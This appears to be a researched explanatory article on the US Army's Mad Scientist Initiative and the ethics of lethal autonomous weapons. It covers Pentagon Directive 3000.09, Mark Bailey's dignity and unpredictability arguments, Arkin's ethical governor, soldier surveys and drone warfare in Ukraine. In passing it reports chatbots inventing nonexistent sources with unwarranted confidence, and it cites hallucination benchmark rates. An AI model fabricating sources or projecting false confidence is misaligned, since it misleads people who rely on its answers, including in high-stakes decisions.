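# How the US Army's Mad Scientist Initiative Has Treated Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Ethics of Military AI

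## The Mad Scientist Initiative and the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons

The Mad Scientist Initiative is a US Army programme that gathers ideas about future warfare from people inside and outside the military. The intelligence staff (G-2) of the Army's Training and Doctrine Command (TRADOC) set it up. One of its recurring subjects is autonomous weapons, which, once switched on, can select and attack targets with no further human action. Diplomats and campaigners usually call the ones that can kill people lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). Two views often appear in the initiative's material. One is that killing must remain a human decision, and the other is that rivals who hand that decision to machines may force the Army to do the same. Neither view is Army policy. The Pentagon's policy on these weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023.

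### How the initiative works

The programme looks for disruptive technologies and ideas by engaging "outsiders and unconventional sources", according to Small Wars Journal's page *Mad Scientists Initiative*. The online military journal also publishes some of the programme's findings. GovCIO Media's *Who Are the Army's Mad Scientists?* describes a team of five with a much wider network around it. In 2017 the programme's director was Lee Grubbs, who worked from Fort Eustis in Virginia.

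The U.S. Army (2016) described the programme as a community website, a monthly online speaker series and conferences at universities. By January 2018 it also had a blog, the Mad Scientist Laboratory, and the U.S. Army (2018) reported three major conferences and two crowdsourcing exercises in the previous year.

A university or research centre normally co-hosts the initiative's conferences. More than 100 people, including some from NATO and South Korea, attended the March 2017 meeting at Georgia Tech, and more than 200 at a time watched online and joined live chatrooms, according to the Georgia Tech Research Institute's *Georgia Tech Hosts Mad Scientists for U.S. Army Symposium* (2017). Visitors could also inspect autonomous vehicles. The Army summarises the talks at such conferences by theme. In its summary of this one, it predicted a battlefield on which everything is smart and connected,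 and on which commanders do best when people and AI work together. The Army also credits the 2017 conferences with helping to develop its Robotics and Autonomy Strategy and its Multi-Domain Battle concept, but this is its own account of its programme, and it did not trace any particular idea from a speaker to a policy.

The other formats draw on more people. In crowdsourcing exercises, the staff collects ideas from a large and varied group. The initiative also runs essay contests. Its page on APAN, a Defense Department network for outside partners, includes a semi-finalist's entry from a 2021 contest with the Army's Sergeants Major Academy. Its podcast, *The Convergence*, began with an interview with Sean McFate and was due to release a new episode every other week, as CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, noted when Margarita Konaev appeared as an early guest. The initiative says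 the podcast has "a distinct focus on divergent viewpoints".

### Whose view is it?

Because a single item can include several contributors' views, it is easy to credit the Army with something a guest said. The Convergence's *Do Androids Dream of Electric War* (2025), an interview with Mark Bailey of the National Intelligence University, opens with an editor's note by the initiative's staff. The note describes the spread of armed drones, asserts that adversaries are racing ahead with military AI, and quotes Directive 3000.09, a congressional primer, and TRADOC Pamphlet 525-92, an official Army publication on large-scale combat. The sentence quoted from the pamphlet has an official standing that the staff's commentary lacks. Two hosts then ask the questions and add their own opinions; one complained that chatbots are often wrong and very confident about it. Bailey's answers, including his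 moral objection to machines that decide who dies, are his own views.

The show notes end with a disclaimer that the views in the post "do not necessarily reflect those of the U.S. Department of Defense", the Army, Army Futures Command or TRADOC. The disclaimer makes no exception for the editor's note, so the staff can speak for the initiative without speaking for the Army. Conference reports need similar care because they mostly condense what speakers argued. An Army official who gives a talk may know the weapons programmes well, but the talk is not official policy.

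### The record on lethal autonomy

The Georgia Tech conference, "Robotics, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy", was on 7 and 8 March 2017. Its speakers included Robert Sadowski, then the Army's chief roboticist, and Alexander Kott, chief scientist of the Army Research Laboratory. The initiative also ran a crowdsourcing exercise on AI and the future battlefield. In April 2019 it held a conference in Austin, Texas, "Disruption and the Future Operational Environment", where Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, spoke on AI and future warfare. A series of webinars on robotics and autonomy followed, and the staff published the slides, notes and videos from them. The Bailey interview, episode 116 of the podcast, came out on 28 August 2025.

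It was among the last items to appear under TRADOC. In 2025 the Army merged TRADOC with Army Futures Command, its modernisation headquarters, to form the Transformation and Training Command, or T2COM. In September of that year War Room, the Army War College's online journal, introduced General Gary Brito as the last TRADOC commander.

The initiative continued after its parent organization closed. It released two episodes of *The Convergence* in early 2026, one in January on wargames about sustaining a force and one on 9 April with Howard Wang on China's view of hybrid warfare. On 28 April, Kott, by then retired from his Army post, opened a new virtual speaker series with a talk on how the Army can prepare for "black swan" technologies. Small Wars Journal's *Army Mad Scientist Laboratory Launches New Virtual Speaker Series* (2026) gave the blog's address as a T2COM site. Neither the two episodes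 nor Kott's talk had lethal autonomy as an announced subject.

### What the Pentagon counts as autonomous

The Pentagon defines autonomous weapons by whether the weapon or an operator selects the target, though guests on the podcast aren't bound by that definition. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (January 2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention ...". An operator-supervised autonomous weapon also selects and engages targets by itself, but its design lets an operator end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected.

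In a semi-autonomous weapon, software may find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot and guide the missile to its target, as long as the operator chooses what to hit. A fire-and-forget missile that locks on after launch also qualifies if its crew follows procedures that maximize the likelihood that the seeker will find only the chosen targets.

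A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not. A drone that an operator sends against one column is therefore semi-autonomous, while a drone that searches a district for any tank of a certain type is autonomous. This distinction quickly becomes unclear in practice. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, from July 2026, gives the hypothetical example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. Under the present wording, it is uncertain whether the swarm may hunt them one by one as parts of a group that a human selected.

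Whether a weapon counts as autonomous or semi-autonomous depends on its intended use as well as its engineering. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the defence company Anduril. It can reportedly complete a mission by itself, but an operator still decides whether it attacks, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive. The military would then be using a potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one.

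Public debate mostly uses different terms, based on a person's place in a decision "loop". With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon proceeds by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves or supervises the attacks. Just Security matches "in the loop" roughly to semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" to operator-supervised ones, which leaves "out of the loop" for autonomous weapons without supervision. The match is loose because an operator can select a whole group of targets once and never approve the individual strikes. The Pentagon's own standard is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". CSIS, a Washington research institute, pointed out in its analysis of the 2012 version of the policy, *DOD Is Updating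 Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy.

### The senior review

The directive contains no ban on autonomous weapons. A military service that wants one must instead get permission from senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. It begins by checking whether the weapon needs this review at all, using a flow chart and, if it likes, advice from a Pentagon working group. Four groups of weapons are exempt and go through ordinary acquisition procedures:

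- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with personnel, or platforms with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks, and that select only materiel targets (equipment, as opposed to people);
- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, again only against materiel targets;
- autonomous weapons that act only against materiel targets and only by non-lethal, non-kinetic means, for example certain kinds of electronic attack.

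An autonomous weapon that selects humans as targets fits none of these, so it needs the review, though it may still pass. The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, mines or unarmed platforms.

The service sends its request to the under secretary of defense for policy. That official, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff review the plans before formal development, which for a large programme starts at an acquisition step called Milestone B. They check that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. The weapon must keep its attacks within the time and area its commander intends. If it can't, it must break off or prompt the operator for more input. The officials also check for safeguards against failure and tampering, a testing plan, a plan for meeting the department's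 AI ethics principles, and a preliminary legal review.

In the second round, before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research official on the panel. The service must have shown by then that trained operators can understand the weapon, switch its functions on and off, and use it lawfully. Tests must cover realistic conditions, including an enemy's countermeasures, and must show that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Someone must keep monitoring the weapon for changes in its surroundings or data that could cause failures. A full legal review is also required. If the panel refuses approval, the service cannot field the weapon. If the service later makes substantial changes to an approved weapon's algorithms, missions, operating environments or target sets, the weapon must go through both rounds again.

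In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review.

The legal reviews assess whether the weapon complies with the law of war, the Pentagon's name for the law of armed conflict, and the people who authorise or operate it must obey that law in each attack. Three of its principles matter most here. Distinction requires attackers to direct force only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions in attack require attackers to do everything feasible to verify targets and spare civilians, and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

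### What changed in 2023, and what may change next

Observers with different sympathies agreed that the 2023 revision left the core of the policy unchanged. Human Rights Watch (2023), which considers the directive an inadequate response to the dangers of autonomous weapons, wrote that the new text did not radically change the old one. Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense, a trade publication, found no major new limits on development and welcomed the flow chart, the working group and several paragraphs of ethics principles as clarifications. The revision kept the standard of appropriate human judgment, but it does differ in substance from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) in some ways.

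| | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Military member of the panel | Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Vice chairman |
| Exempt defensive weapons | Those defending crewed bases and platforms, if they do not select humans as targets | Adds networked defence and the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels; materiel targets only |
| Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms that lose communications | Must not select new targets by themselves | No separate rule |
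| Waiver for urgent need | Cannot remove the legal review | No stated exception for the legal review |
| AI ethics principles | None | Weapons with AI must be consistent with the department's 2020 principles |

The missing rule on lost communications probably matters less than it seems, because a drone designed to choose new targets after losing its link would count as autonomous and so would need the review unless another exemption covered it. The waiver probably matters less than it seems too, because the waiver clause does not cover a separate paragraph of the 2023 text that requires the services to carry out legal reviews. Congress has nonetheless enacted a provision on the notification of waivers under the directive, recorded in the AGORA database of AI laws as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

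In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates to 5 June, President Trump gave the secretary of war (his administration's name for the defense secretary) 90 days to issue an updated directive and told him to review it every year after that. The deadline therefore fell in early September, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* also reported. As of early December 2026, it is unconfirmed whether the Pentagon met the deadline. A new text could change the definitions and procedures described above, which all come from the 2023 version.

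Meanwhile, Pentagon officials want a new four-star command for drones and other uncrewed systems to begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), published on 2 December.

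## The view that a machine should not decide to kill

Robert Sadowski, then the Army's chief roboticist, told the March 2017 Mad Scientist conference that the Army would not have "unmanned Terminator robots" wandering about in combat. Kimmons (2017), in *'Mad scientists' discuss emerging tech as Army releases strategy on robots*, also reported his view that humans would remain in charge of any decision to kill, however much else the machines did on their own.

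Kimmons quoted no reason for that promise. Sadowski's reason for keeping soldiers with self-driving convoys was practical, since somebody has to guard the cargo. The promise also went further than Pentagon policy, because the 2012 directive then in force did not ban autonomous weapons. In its new robotics strategy, released during the conference, the Army predicted that autonomous systems would be fully part of the force by 2040.

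Eight years later, on The Convergence, Mark Bailey gave reasons for this view. He trained as an engineer, served as an Army biodefence officer, and then worked as a data scientist for several intelligence agencies. He now teaches at the National Intelligence University and is still a reservist. Some of his arguments are moral and others are about engineering.

### Dignity and the psychological cost of killing

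Bailey's central argument comes from Kant. Human beings are valuable in themselves, and any acceptable moral system must respect that value. A machine cannot appreciate a person's humanity, so when it decides that someone should die, it cannot give that person the respect they are owed. Bailey concluded that it is wrong to let a machine make that decision.

The argument predates the podcast. Sharkey (2018) cites versions of it going back to 2012, along with several critics. The main difficulty is explaining how an autonomous weapon violates human dignity in a way that an artillery shell doesn't, since nobody considers the humanity of each person under a barrage either. The political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus examined three ethical arguments against autonomous weapons, including one about dignity, and found that some fail to distinguish these weapons from established ones, though he still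 considers autonomous weapons problematic at present.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow defends the intuition more cautiously. In *Robots and respect*, he argues that critics have underrated the case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings, but that such targeting may still fail to respect the enemy's humanity. He concedes that the strongest form of his argument works only if the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is just a tool that a commander uses to kill, the objection is much weaker. Bailey assumes that a machine can make the decision itself, which is why he exempts an automated gun that fires at anything inside an area its commander has marked. Closer To Truth's *Non-conscious on conscious violence* suggests that this would matter because people find it abhorrent that something without consciousness could decide to kill someone who has it. That explanation fits Bailey's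 remarks well, but it would also mean that the objection weakens if machines ever become conscious.

Bailey's other moral argument is that the suffering soldiers often feel after killing holds back some of war's brutality. A machine would probably feel nothing, so it would lack this restraint. He added that he is not a combat veteran and was going by what he knows of people who are.

This is an empirical claim, and Bailey offered no data for it. *Conscientious Centaurs*, published by Marine Corps University, says there is little research on how autonomous weapons affect the troops who would use them, morally or psychologically. Handing over the killing to machines might spare those troops some trauma, or it might make them indifferent to the deaths.

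### Machines that nobody can predict

Bailey's engineering argument starts by comparing a neural network with a straight line fitted to data. An analyst who fits a line gets a slope and an intercept, and can say what each means physically. A neural network also fits a function to data, but the function may have billions of parameters, and nobody can say what most of them mean. Engineers can see the network's prediction without knowing how it came about.

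He argues that the military buys equipment on the assumption that it will perform the same way each time in the same conditions. Nobody can guarantee this of an opaque model, which may also behave in ways that nobody could have predicted from its design. If engineers cannot explain a model, they will struggle to make it do what people want, which researchers call the alignment problem. If they fail at that, they will also struggle to control it. In a lethal weapon, he said, the results could be devastating.

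The argument is weakest where it infers that an unexplained system can't be tested. Testers can measure how often a system makes mistakes without knowing why, and doctors prescribe some drugs whose workings they only partly understand. But the measured error rate holds only for conditions like those of the test, and an enemy will try hard to create different ones. Opaque systems can therefore be tested, but their opacity limits how far anyone can trust the results in a real war.

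Bailey's remedy suggests that he thinks the purchasing process can be at least partly fixed. The Pentagon rates a technology's progress from laboratory to deployment on a scale of technology readiness levels. One of Bailey's students designed an equivalent scale for AI that accounts for explainability and alignment, and a system can move back down it when its context changes. The 2023 directive similarly requires the senior review to be repeated after substantial changes. Bailey is more pessimistic in his book, however. According to a review of it, Strategic Studies Quarterly's *Unknowable Minds*, he argues that humans may never fully understand how AI makes decisions, because AI and people solve the same problems differently. The reviewer, writing for Air University Press, found some of his arguments speculative and thought that scientific readers might want more evidence that machine intentions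 are unknowable.

One of the podcast's hosts gave a more everyday example. He and his colleagues had often asked chatbots for their sources, clicked on the links and found that the sources did not exist. He said such mistakes are unacceptable when lives depend on the answer.

By late 2026, how often a chatbot makes things up depends heavily on which one it is. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and calculates a "hallucination rate":

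wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model either gets wrong or declines. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20 has a rate of 50%, although it gave a wrong answer to only a fifth of the questions. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), the lowest rates were 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51% at its maximum effort setting in September, down from 92% for its predecessor. The firm removed some of the easier questions in October, so the September figures are not strictly comparable with Google's.

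The questions cover business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities, but not targeting, so a model that does very well on them could still mistake a tractor for an armoured vehicle. The host's point about unwarranted confidence still applies to weapons. The comparable figure would be how often a weapon fires in doubtful cases when it should have held fire or referred the decision to its operator.

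Because of this unpredictability, Bailey advised the military to first use AI where a mistake can't spread into a catastrophe, such as helping analysts sort large amounts of data, with people checking the output. This would be useful in itself and would teach the force what AI gets wrong. He said the people checking must know the subject, just as a calculator is only useful to someone who understands arithmetic.

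The advice is sensible, but it has two difficulties. Bailey himself called speed the whole point of military AI, and careful checking uses up some of the time saved. Analysis is also not always low-risk. If an analyst's work goes into a list of targets, an error the checker misses can kill people, just as an error in a weapon can.

### If the machine never made a mistake

The International Committee of the Red Cross divides objections to these weapons into those that depend on the technology's limits and those that would hold however capable the technology became, according to The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018). Bailey did not divide his case this way, but a good test of it is whether his objections would still hold against a weapon that identified every target correctly and never broke the law of armed conflict.

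The argument from opaque models would then fail because the weapon's behaviour would no longer be in doubt. The safety reason for starting with low-risk work would also disappear. The dignity argument would be unaffected because it does not depend on the machine making errors.

The strength of Bailey's argument about psychological burden depends on what "reliable" means. If it means that a machine always obeys the law, the machine commits no atrocities and needs no conscience to restrain it. The argument is stronger if "reliable" means that the machine does whatever its commander orders, because it would then carry out an order to massacre civilians that some soldiers would balk at.

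So only the dignity argument supports a permanent rule against machines that decide to kill. The other arguments support waiting until the technology improves. Bailey hoped for a treaty but feared that competition would push countries to build the weapons without waiting.

### Would a machine behave better than a soldier?

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, thinks that machines could eventually fight more ethically than people do, though he doesn't expect them to be perfect. In *Ethical Restraint of Lethal Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2014), he called the present level of civilian deaths "utterly and wholly unacceptable" and argued that robots could in time comply with the law of armed conflict better than human soldiers.

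This is the most serious challenge to Bailey because it treats soldiers' emotions as a source of abuse, whereas he is thinking of the soldier whose conscience stops him. Arkin is thinking of soldiers who are frightened or have just lost a friend. He cites a 2006 survey of US troops in Iraq by an advisory team from the Army surgeon general's office. About 10% of soldiers and Marines reported mistreating civilians (hitting or kicking them, or damaging property, when it wasn't necessary). Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines thought that troops owed non-combatants dignity and respect. Very angry troops were twice as likely to behave unethically as those with low levels of anger, and losing a team member was also associated with more violations.

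Arkin argues that a robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire while it is unsure of a target. Its designers can leave out anger and frustration. It can combine information from many sensors faster than a person can, and it need not be prone to "scenario fulfilment", the habit of reading new information as confirming what one expects. Arkin mentions this habit as a possible factor when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

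His design includes an "ethical governor" that blocks or alters any lethal action that would break rules taken from the law of war and the rules of engagement. The robot could also refuse an unethical order. If the refusal worked, it would address the worry that a machine would obey a murderous commander.

The evidence for this was thin in 2014, as Arkin acknowledged. He had tested a proof of concept in simulated missions. The problems he listed as unsolved included telling combatants from civilians, recognising that a fighter has surrendered or is wounded, and judging proportionality. He wanted such robots used only alongside soldiers in wars between states, for specialised missions such as clearing rooms or countering snipers, and he preferred a moratorium to a ban. The survey shows that anger and misconduct go together, but it doesn't show how often soldiers kill unlawfully or whether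 a robot would do so less often. ASU College of Law's *2025 GETS Program* (2025) lists a talk by Arkin on how to evaluate the ethical performance of autonomous weapons.

Bailey's other remarks suggest how he would answer. He would probably begin with the recognition software that supplies information to the ethical governor. A rule against shooting civilians doesn't protect a civilian whom the software has labelled a combatant, and if the software is an opaque neural network, nobody can be sure in advance how it will label people in a new battle. He might add that a machine that feels no anger also feels no pity. He would presumably also say that even a lawful killing by a machine fails to respect the person killed.

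The argument about recognition software is strong against a design tested only in simulation. The dignity argument is harder to defend if Arkin is right that robots would kill fewer civilians. Civilians have dignity too, and more of them would then die if humans kept the decision to kill. Anyone who relies on the dignity argument has to explain why it justifies those deaths.

Arkin's figures also point to better ethics training as a remedy that needs no robots. In the 2006 survey, 28% of soldiers and 31% of Marines said they had faced ethical situations in which they did not know what to do, despite their training. The Army's Chaplain Corps is responsible for ethics training, and Reed (2024), a chaplain, sees an opportunity for it to teach AI ethics as well. The Mad Scientist Laboratory has published a post by Nathan White, "Thoughts on AI and Ethics… from the Chaplain Corps", which the initiative's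 staff listed as related reading for the Bailey episode.

### What soldiers told the Army's weapons researchers

Bailey and Arkin both make claims about soldiers. Researchers at the Army's Armaments Center in New Jersey asked soldiers themselves what they thought of autonomous weapons. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems*, collected answers between December 2023 and September 2024, partly online and partly in person after field exercises. Most of the respondents were American. They used four questionnaires:

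| Subject | Sample size | Format |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons | 88 | 15 open questions seeking opinions and advice for engineers |
| Robots on the battlefield, armed or not | 140 | Level of agreement with 10 statements |
| Confidence an AI must report before a soldier acts | 22 | 18 items covering a human, a four-legged robot and a vehicle as targets |
| The same, under stricter and looser rules for opening fire | 10 | 16 items, as a pilot |

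Some soldiers would never use a lethal autonomous weapon. Others would accept one if a human supervised it, gave permission or pulled the trigger, and some would let AI identify, target and attack by itself. Mezzacappa and colleagues' summary does not show which position was most common because it gives no count for each. Respondents were generally more comfortable with AI for non-lethal tasks such as surveillance and target detection, which is similar to what Bailey recommends.

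Most of their worries were about whether the weapons would work. They mentioned malfunctions, bad weather, battery life, lost network connections and poor adaptation to the unexpected. They also worried about harm to friendly troops and bystanders, and wanted an emergency stop and an explanation of how the system had reached its output. A perfectly reliable machine would remove most of these concerns. But the researchers had asked for guidance for weapons engineers, which invites technical answers, so the responses don't show that soldiers reject the dignity argument.

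In their written answers, participants wanted the weapon to tell friend from foe correctly at least 90% of the time, and some suggested 100% for friendly forces and civilians. On the confidence questionnaire, the average level they required before acting was 70 to 80%. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the questionnaire covered several stages of an attack, starting with finding a target, and less is at stake in the early stages. But an AI's reported confidence is useful only if it matches how often the AI is right, and the podcast host found that chatbots' confidence did not.

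The researchers urge caution about these thresholds because so few people answered. They also admit some questions were hard to read and that they should have distinguished more clearly between semi-autonomous and fully autonomous weapons. They want future surveys to question soldiers who have used a specific weapon, so the answers depend less on speculation.

*Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) reports similar doubts among service members, who generally questioned the merits of teaming up with AI in a hypothetical war against a near-peer adversary. Their trust depended on the machine's technical specifications, how effective they thought it was, and regulatory oversight.

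## The view that rivals may force the Army to delegate killing

The competition that Bailey feared is, for other people, a reason for the United States to build autonomous weapons. Their argument has four steps:

1. AI speeds up combat until people can't keep pace.
2. Rivals accept fewer ethical limits than the United States does, so they will let machines choose whom to attack.
3. A force that waits for a human to approve each attack will lose to one that doesn't.
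4. The United States may therefore have to delegate the decision too, whatever it thinks of the ethics.

These steps usually appear separately in the initiative's material. The conclusion also depends on three claims that people often treat as one: that rivals will field such weapons, that the weapons will give them an advantage, and that the advantage would justify copying them. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a weapon can turn out to be useless after a country fields it, and can be wrong to use even if it works.

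### Combat at machine speed

The initiative's crowdsourcing exercise on AI began on 10 October, almost certainly in 2018, since the blog published its takeaways between a June 2018 post and the announcement of a contest for 2019. About 115 people from military units, government agencies, technology companies, universities and elsewhere submitted ideas. In its summary, the Mad Scientist Initiative called lethal autonomy an important topic but thought AI's uses went much further. It expected AI to enable "future warfare at machine speed" and to disrupt battlefield rhythms built around people.

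The staff sorted the ideas for the Army's coming wargames under three headings: intelligence and reconnaissance, logistics, and command and control. None of these is about weapons, and an army could speed up all three while still having a person approve each attack. But that approval might then be the slowest step, so the case for speed could become a case for delegating the decision to machines.

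Mathison Hall, a Marine infantry officer, won the paper contest for the initiative's July 2017 conference at Georgetown University with a scenario about an automated battlefield. Army Times reported his suggestion that there might be a "Human Horizon" in 30 to 40 years or sooner, with machines fighting each other. The infantry would shrink to special operations and civil affairs troops, who would do the work that still needed people on the ground. TRADOC released a paper at the same conference that predicted 20 years of rapid progress and then 15 years of "contested equality", in which the United States would no longer be supreme.

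In *Influence at Machine Speed*, blog contributor Telley (2018) ranked AI-driven propaganda as a more pressing strategic threat than "slaughter-bots". Seven years later, Bailey similarly told the podcast that he expected AI to cause a crisis over what is true before it caused anything else.

Robert Work opened the robotics sessions at the Austin conference on 24 April 2019 with a talk titled "AI and Future Warfare: The Rise of the Robots (and Army Futures Command)", according to the agenda, the Mad Scientist Initiative's *Mad Scientist Conference* (2019). A year later, in a conversation published by CNAS (2020), a Washington think tank, he gave a reason for delegation that was unrelated to rivals. He described an Army experiment in which fairly simple AI did a dangerous job without putting anyone at risk, and said the soldiers who took part would now want a robot to go first. He added that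 everything depended on whether operators trusted the machine, because autonomy means delegating to it.

Saving soldiers' lives is a good reason to send robots ahead, even if no rival has robots. But it isn't by itself a reason to let robots choose targets, since a robot can clear a path through an obstacle without deciding to kill anyone.

### The claim that rivals have fewer scruples

After the Austin conference, TRADOC published ten takeaways, which the trade site Soldier Systems reprinted as *Top 10 Takeaways from US Army’s Mad Scientist Initiative Meeting*. The first was that the Army was having an "Own the Night" moment, an allusion to its earlier advantage in night fighting, and now had the chance to own unmanned and autonomous warfare. The list doesn't name the speakers behind its points, so readers can't tell from it what Work said.

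Another takeaway was that firm rules on autonomy might speed up development, because researchers unsure of what the Pentagon would allow were hesitating. But the rules might also slow development and create an "asymmetry" with adversaries. So in 2019 the staff already worried that adversaries would accept fewer limits. They also wanted the Army to dominate autonomous warfare, which means pressure from rivals was not the Army's only reason for pursuing it.

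By August 2025 the staff were writing of an "asymmetry in ethics". As evidence, in the editor's note to the Bailey interview, they cited Chinese military thinkers' hopes that AI would let China skip stages of development and overtake the United States, and Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. They also quoted the congressional primer, which reports that some senior American defence leaders think the United States "may be compelled" to develop LAWS if its competitors do.

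None of this is evidence about ethics. The Chinese and Russian statements show ambition, which American officials have too. The primer reports what some leaders have said about a hypothetical case. It notes that the United States is not known to have such weapons, and it doesn't say that the competitors have them.

One of the hosts asked Bailey whether the Chinese military's pursuit of an "intelligentized" force gave it an advantage, and how differences in moral weight might matter. His answer was more even-handed than the note. He said Americans and people in other countries may each overlook risks that the other sees. He still expected adversaries to put AI into potentially catastrophic systems, partly because some of them might assign moral weight differently.

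### What Chinese military writers expect

Intelligentized warfare is the Chinese military's term for warfare built around AI. The Convergence's staff, introducing the May 2023 podcast episode *Chatty Cathy, Open the Pod Bay Doors*, described it as bringing AI's speed to planning, command and decision support. They reported that Xi Jinping wanted China to pursue it at the same time as mechanization and "informatization" (building networked, information-based forces). A military could do all of this without weapons that pick their own targets.

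Chinese writers do make the argument about speed. CNA, an American research organisation, found in *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (2021) that they predicted AI would accelerate the whole cycle of military decisions. Some thought it would favour whichever side moved first and make war more likely. CNA based the study on 52 articles published between October 2017 and December 2020 in outlets affiliated with the Communist Party, the government or the military.

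A more dramatic article, which ran in several Chinese government journals, predicted that human fighters would "fade away" from the front line, according to The National Interest's *China’s Scary Vision of Future Warfare*. The Mad Scientist Laboratory seems to have featured the same article in its post "'Intelligentization' and a Chinese Vision of Future War".

It is unclear how far such articles predict what China will do. Bassler and Noon, writing in 2021 for CSBA, a defence think tank in Washington, warned that the writings about leapfrogging the United States are not authoritative. They could not tell whether China was close to a military revolution or was "merely stumbling along" behind ideas that the US military had pursued since the Cold War. This is a serious problem for the 2025 editor's note, which relied on the leapfrog claim.

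A Hoover Institution paper traces some of China's military AI priorities to the Third Offset Strategy, the Pentagon's plan to stay ahead through technologies such as robotics and AI. Work championed that plan as deputy secretary of defense. If the paper is right, American efforts to get ahead helped to produce the Chinese programme that Americans now cite as a reason to hurry. The paper warns that enthusiasm for military AI on both sides could threaten strategic stability.

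### Promises, votes and weapons

In 2018 China told UN talks in Geneva that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. It defined these weapons very narrowly. Among other things, they had to be impossible to stop once started, kill indiscriminately and be able to learn beyond what people expected. Hardly any army would want a weapon like that, so China's position barely restricts it.

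Russia has opposed a new treaty and argued that existing law is enough. When the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, Russia voted against it, China abstained and the United States voted in favour. But in late 2025 the United States joined Russia in voting against a later resolution. Votes are a poor measure of scruples, but this one weakens any argument that uses them to show the United States is more restrained than its rivals.

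The evidence of what each country has fielded is patchier. Mark Esper, then US defense secretary, said in 2019 that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones advertised as capable of fully autonomous lethal strikes. An advertisement doesn't show that the drones work, or that China's own forces use them that way. The evidence on Russia is more direct. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service described a Russian attack drone, the V2U, that uses AI to search for and select targets by itself. Ukraine was describing its enemy's weapon, but if its account is accurate, the V2U meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon.

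The latest sign of restraint is hard to assess. Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

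If Bessent's account is right, Xi has accepted a principle that sounds stricter than the Pentagon's policy, which allows autonomous weapons. But "involved" could mean as little as a commander launching a drone and letting it pick its own targets. Without a written text, neither country can hold the other to the principle.

So some rivals will probably field autonomous weapons, and Russia may already have. The claim that rivals are less scrupulous than the United States is harder to support. It may well be true of Russia, given its record with chemical weapons, but the initiative's material doesn't establish it for China.

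### Autonomy in Ukraine

The editor's note cites Ukraine and Yemen's Houthi movement as users of "autonomous weapons". Most small attack drones in Ukraine don't fit the Pentagon's definition, because a pilot watches a video feed, picks the target and steers the drone into it. The pilot needs a radio link, and both sides jam those links heavily.

Developers responded with machine vision. The pilot still chooses the target, but software locks on to it and flies the last part of the route, so jamming near the target no longer matters much. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a CSIS study by Kateryna Bondar (2025), estimated that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%.

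That is a huge advantage, and it doesn't require a machine to decide whom to kill, since these drones are only semi-autonomous. Ukraine is therefore good evidence that autonomy in flying and guidance wins battles, but people often cite it as though it showed the same about choosing targets.

Jamming is a real argument for going further than semi-autonomous drones. If it cuts the link before the pilot has found a target, a semi-autonomous drone is useless, while a drone that can find its own targets may still do damage. But it may also hit a civilian lorry or one of its own side's vehicles. Whether such drones give an advantage depends on how often they attack the right target under jamming and camouflage, and Ukraine's description of the V2U doesn't settle that.

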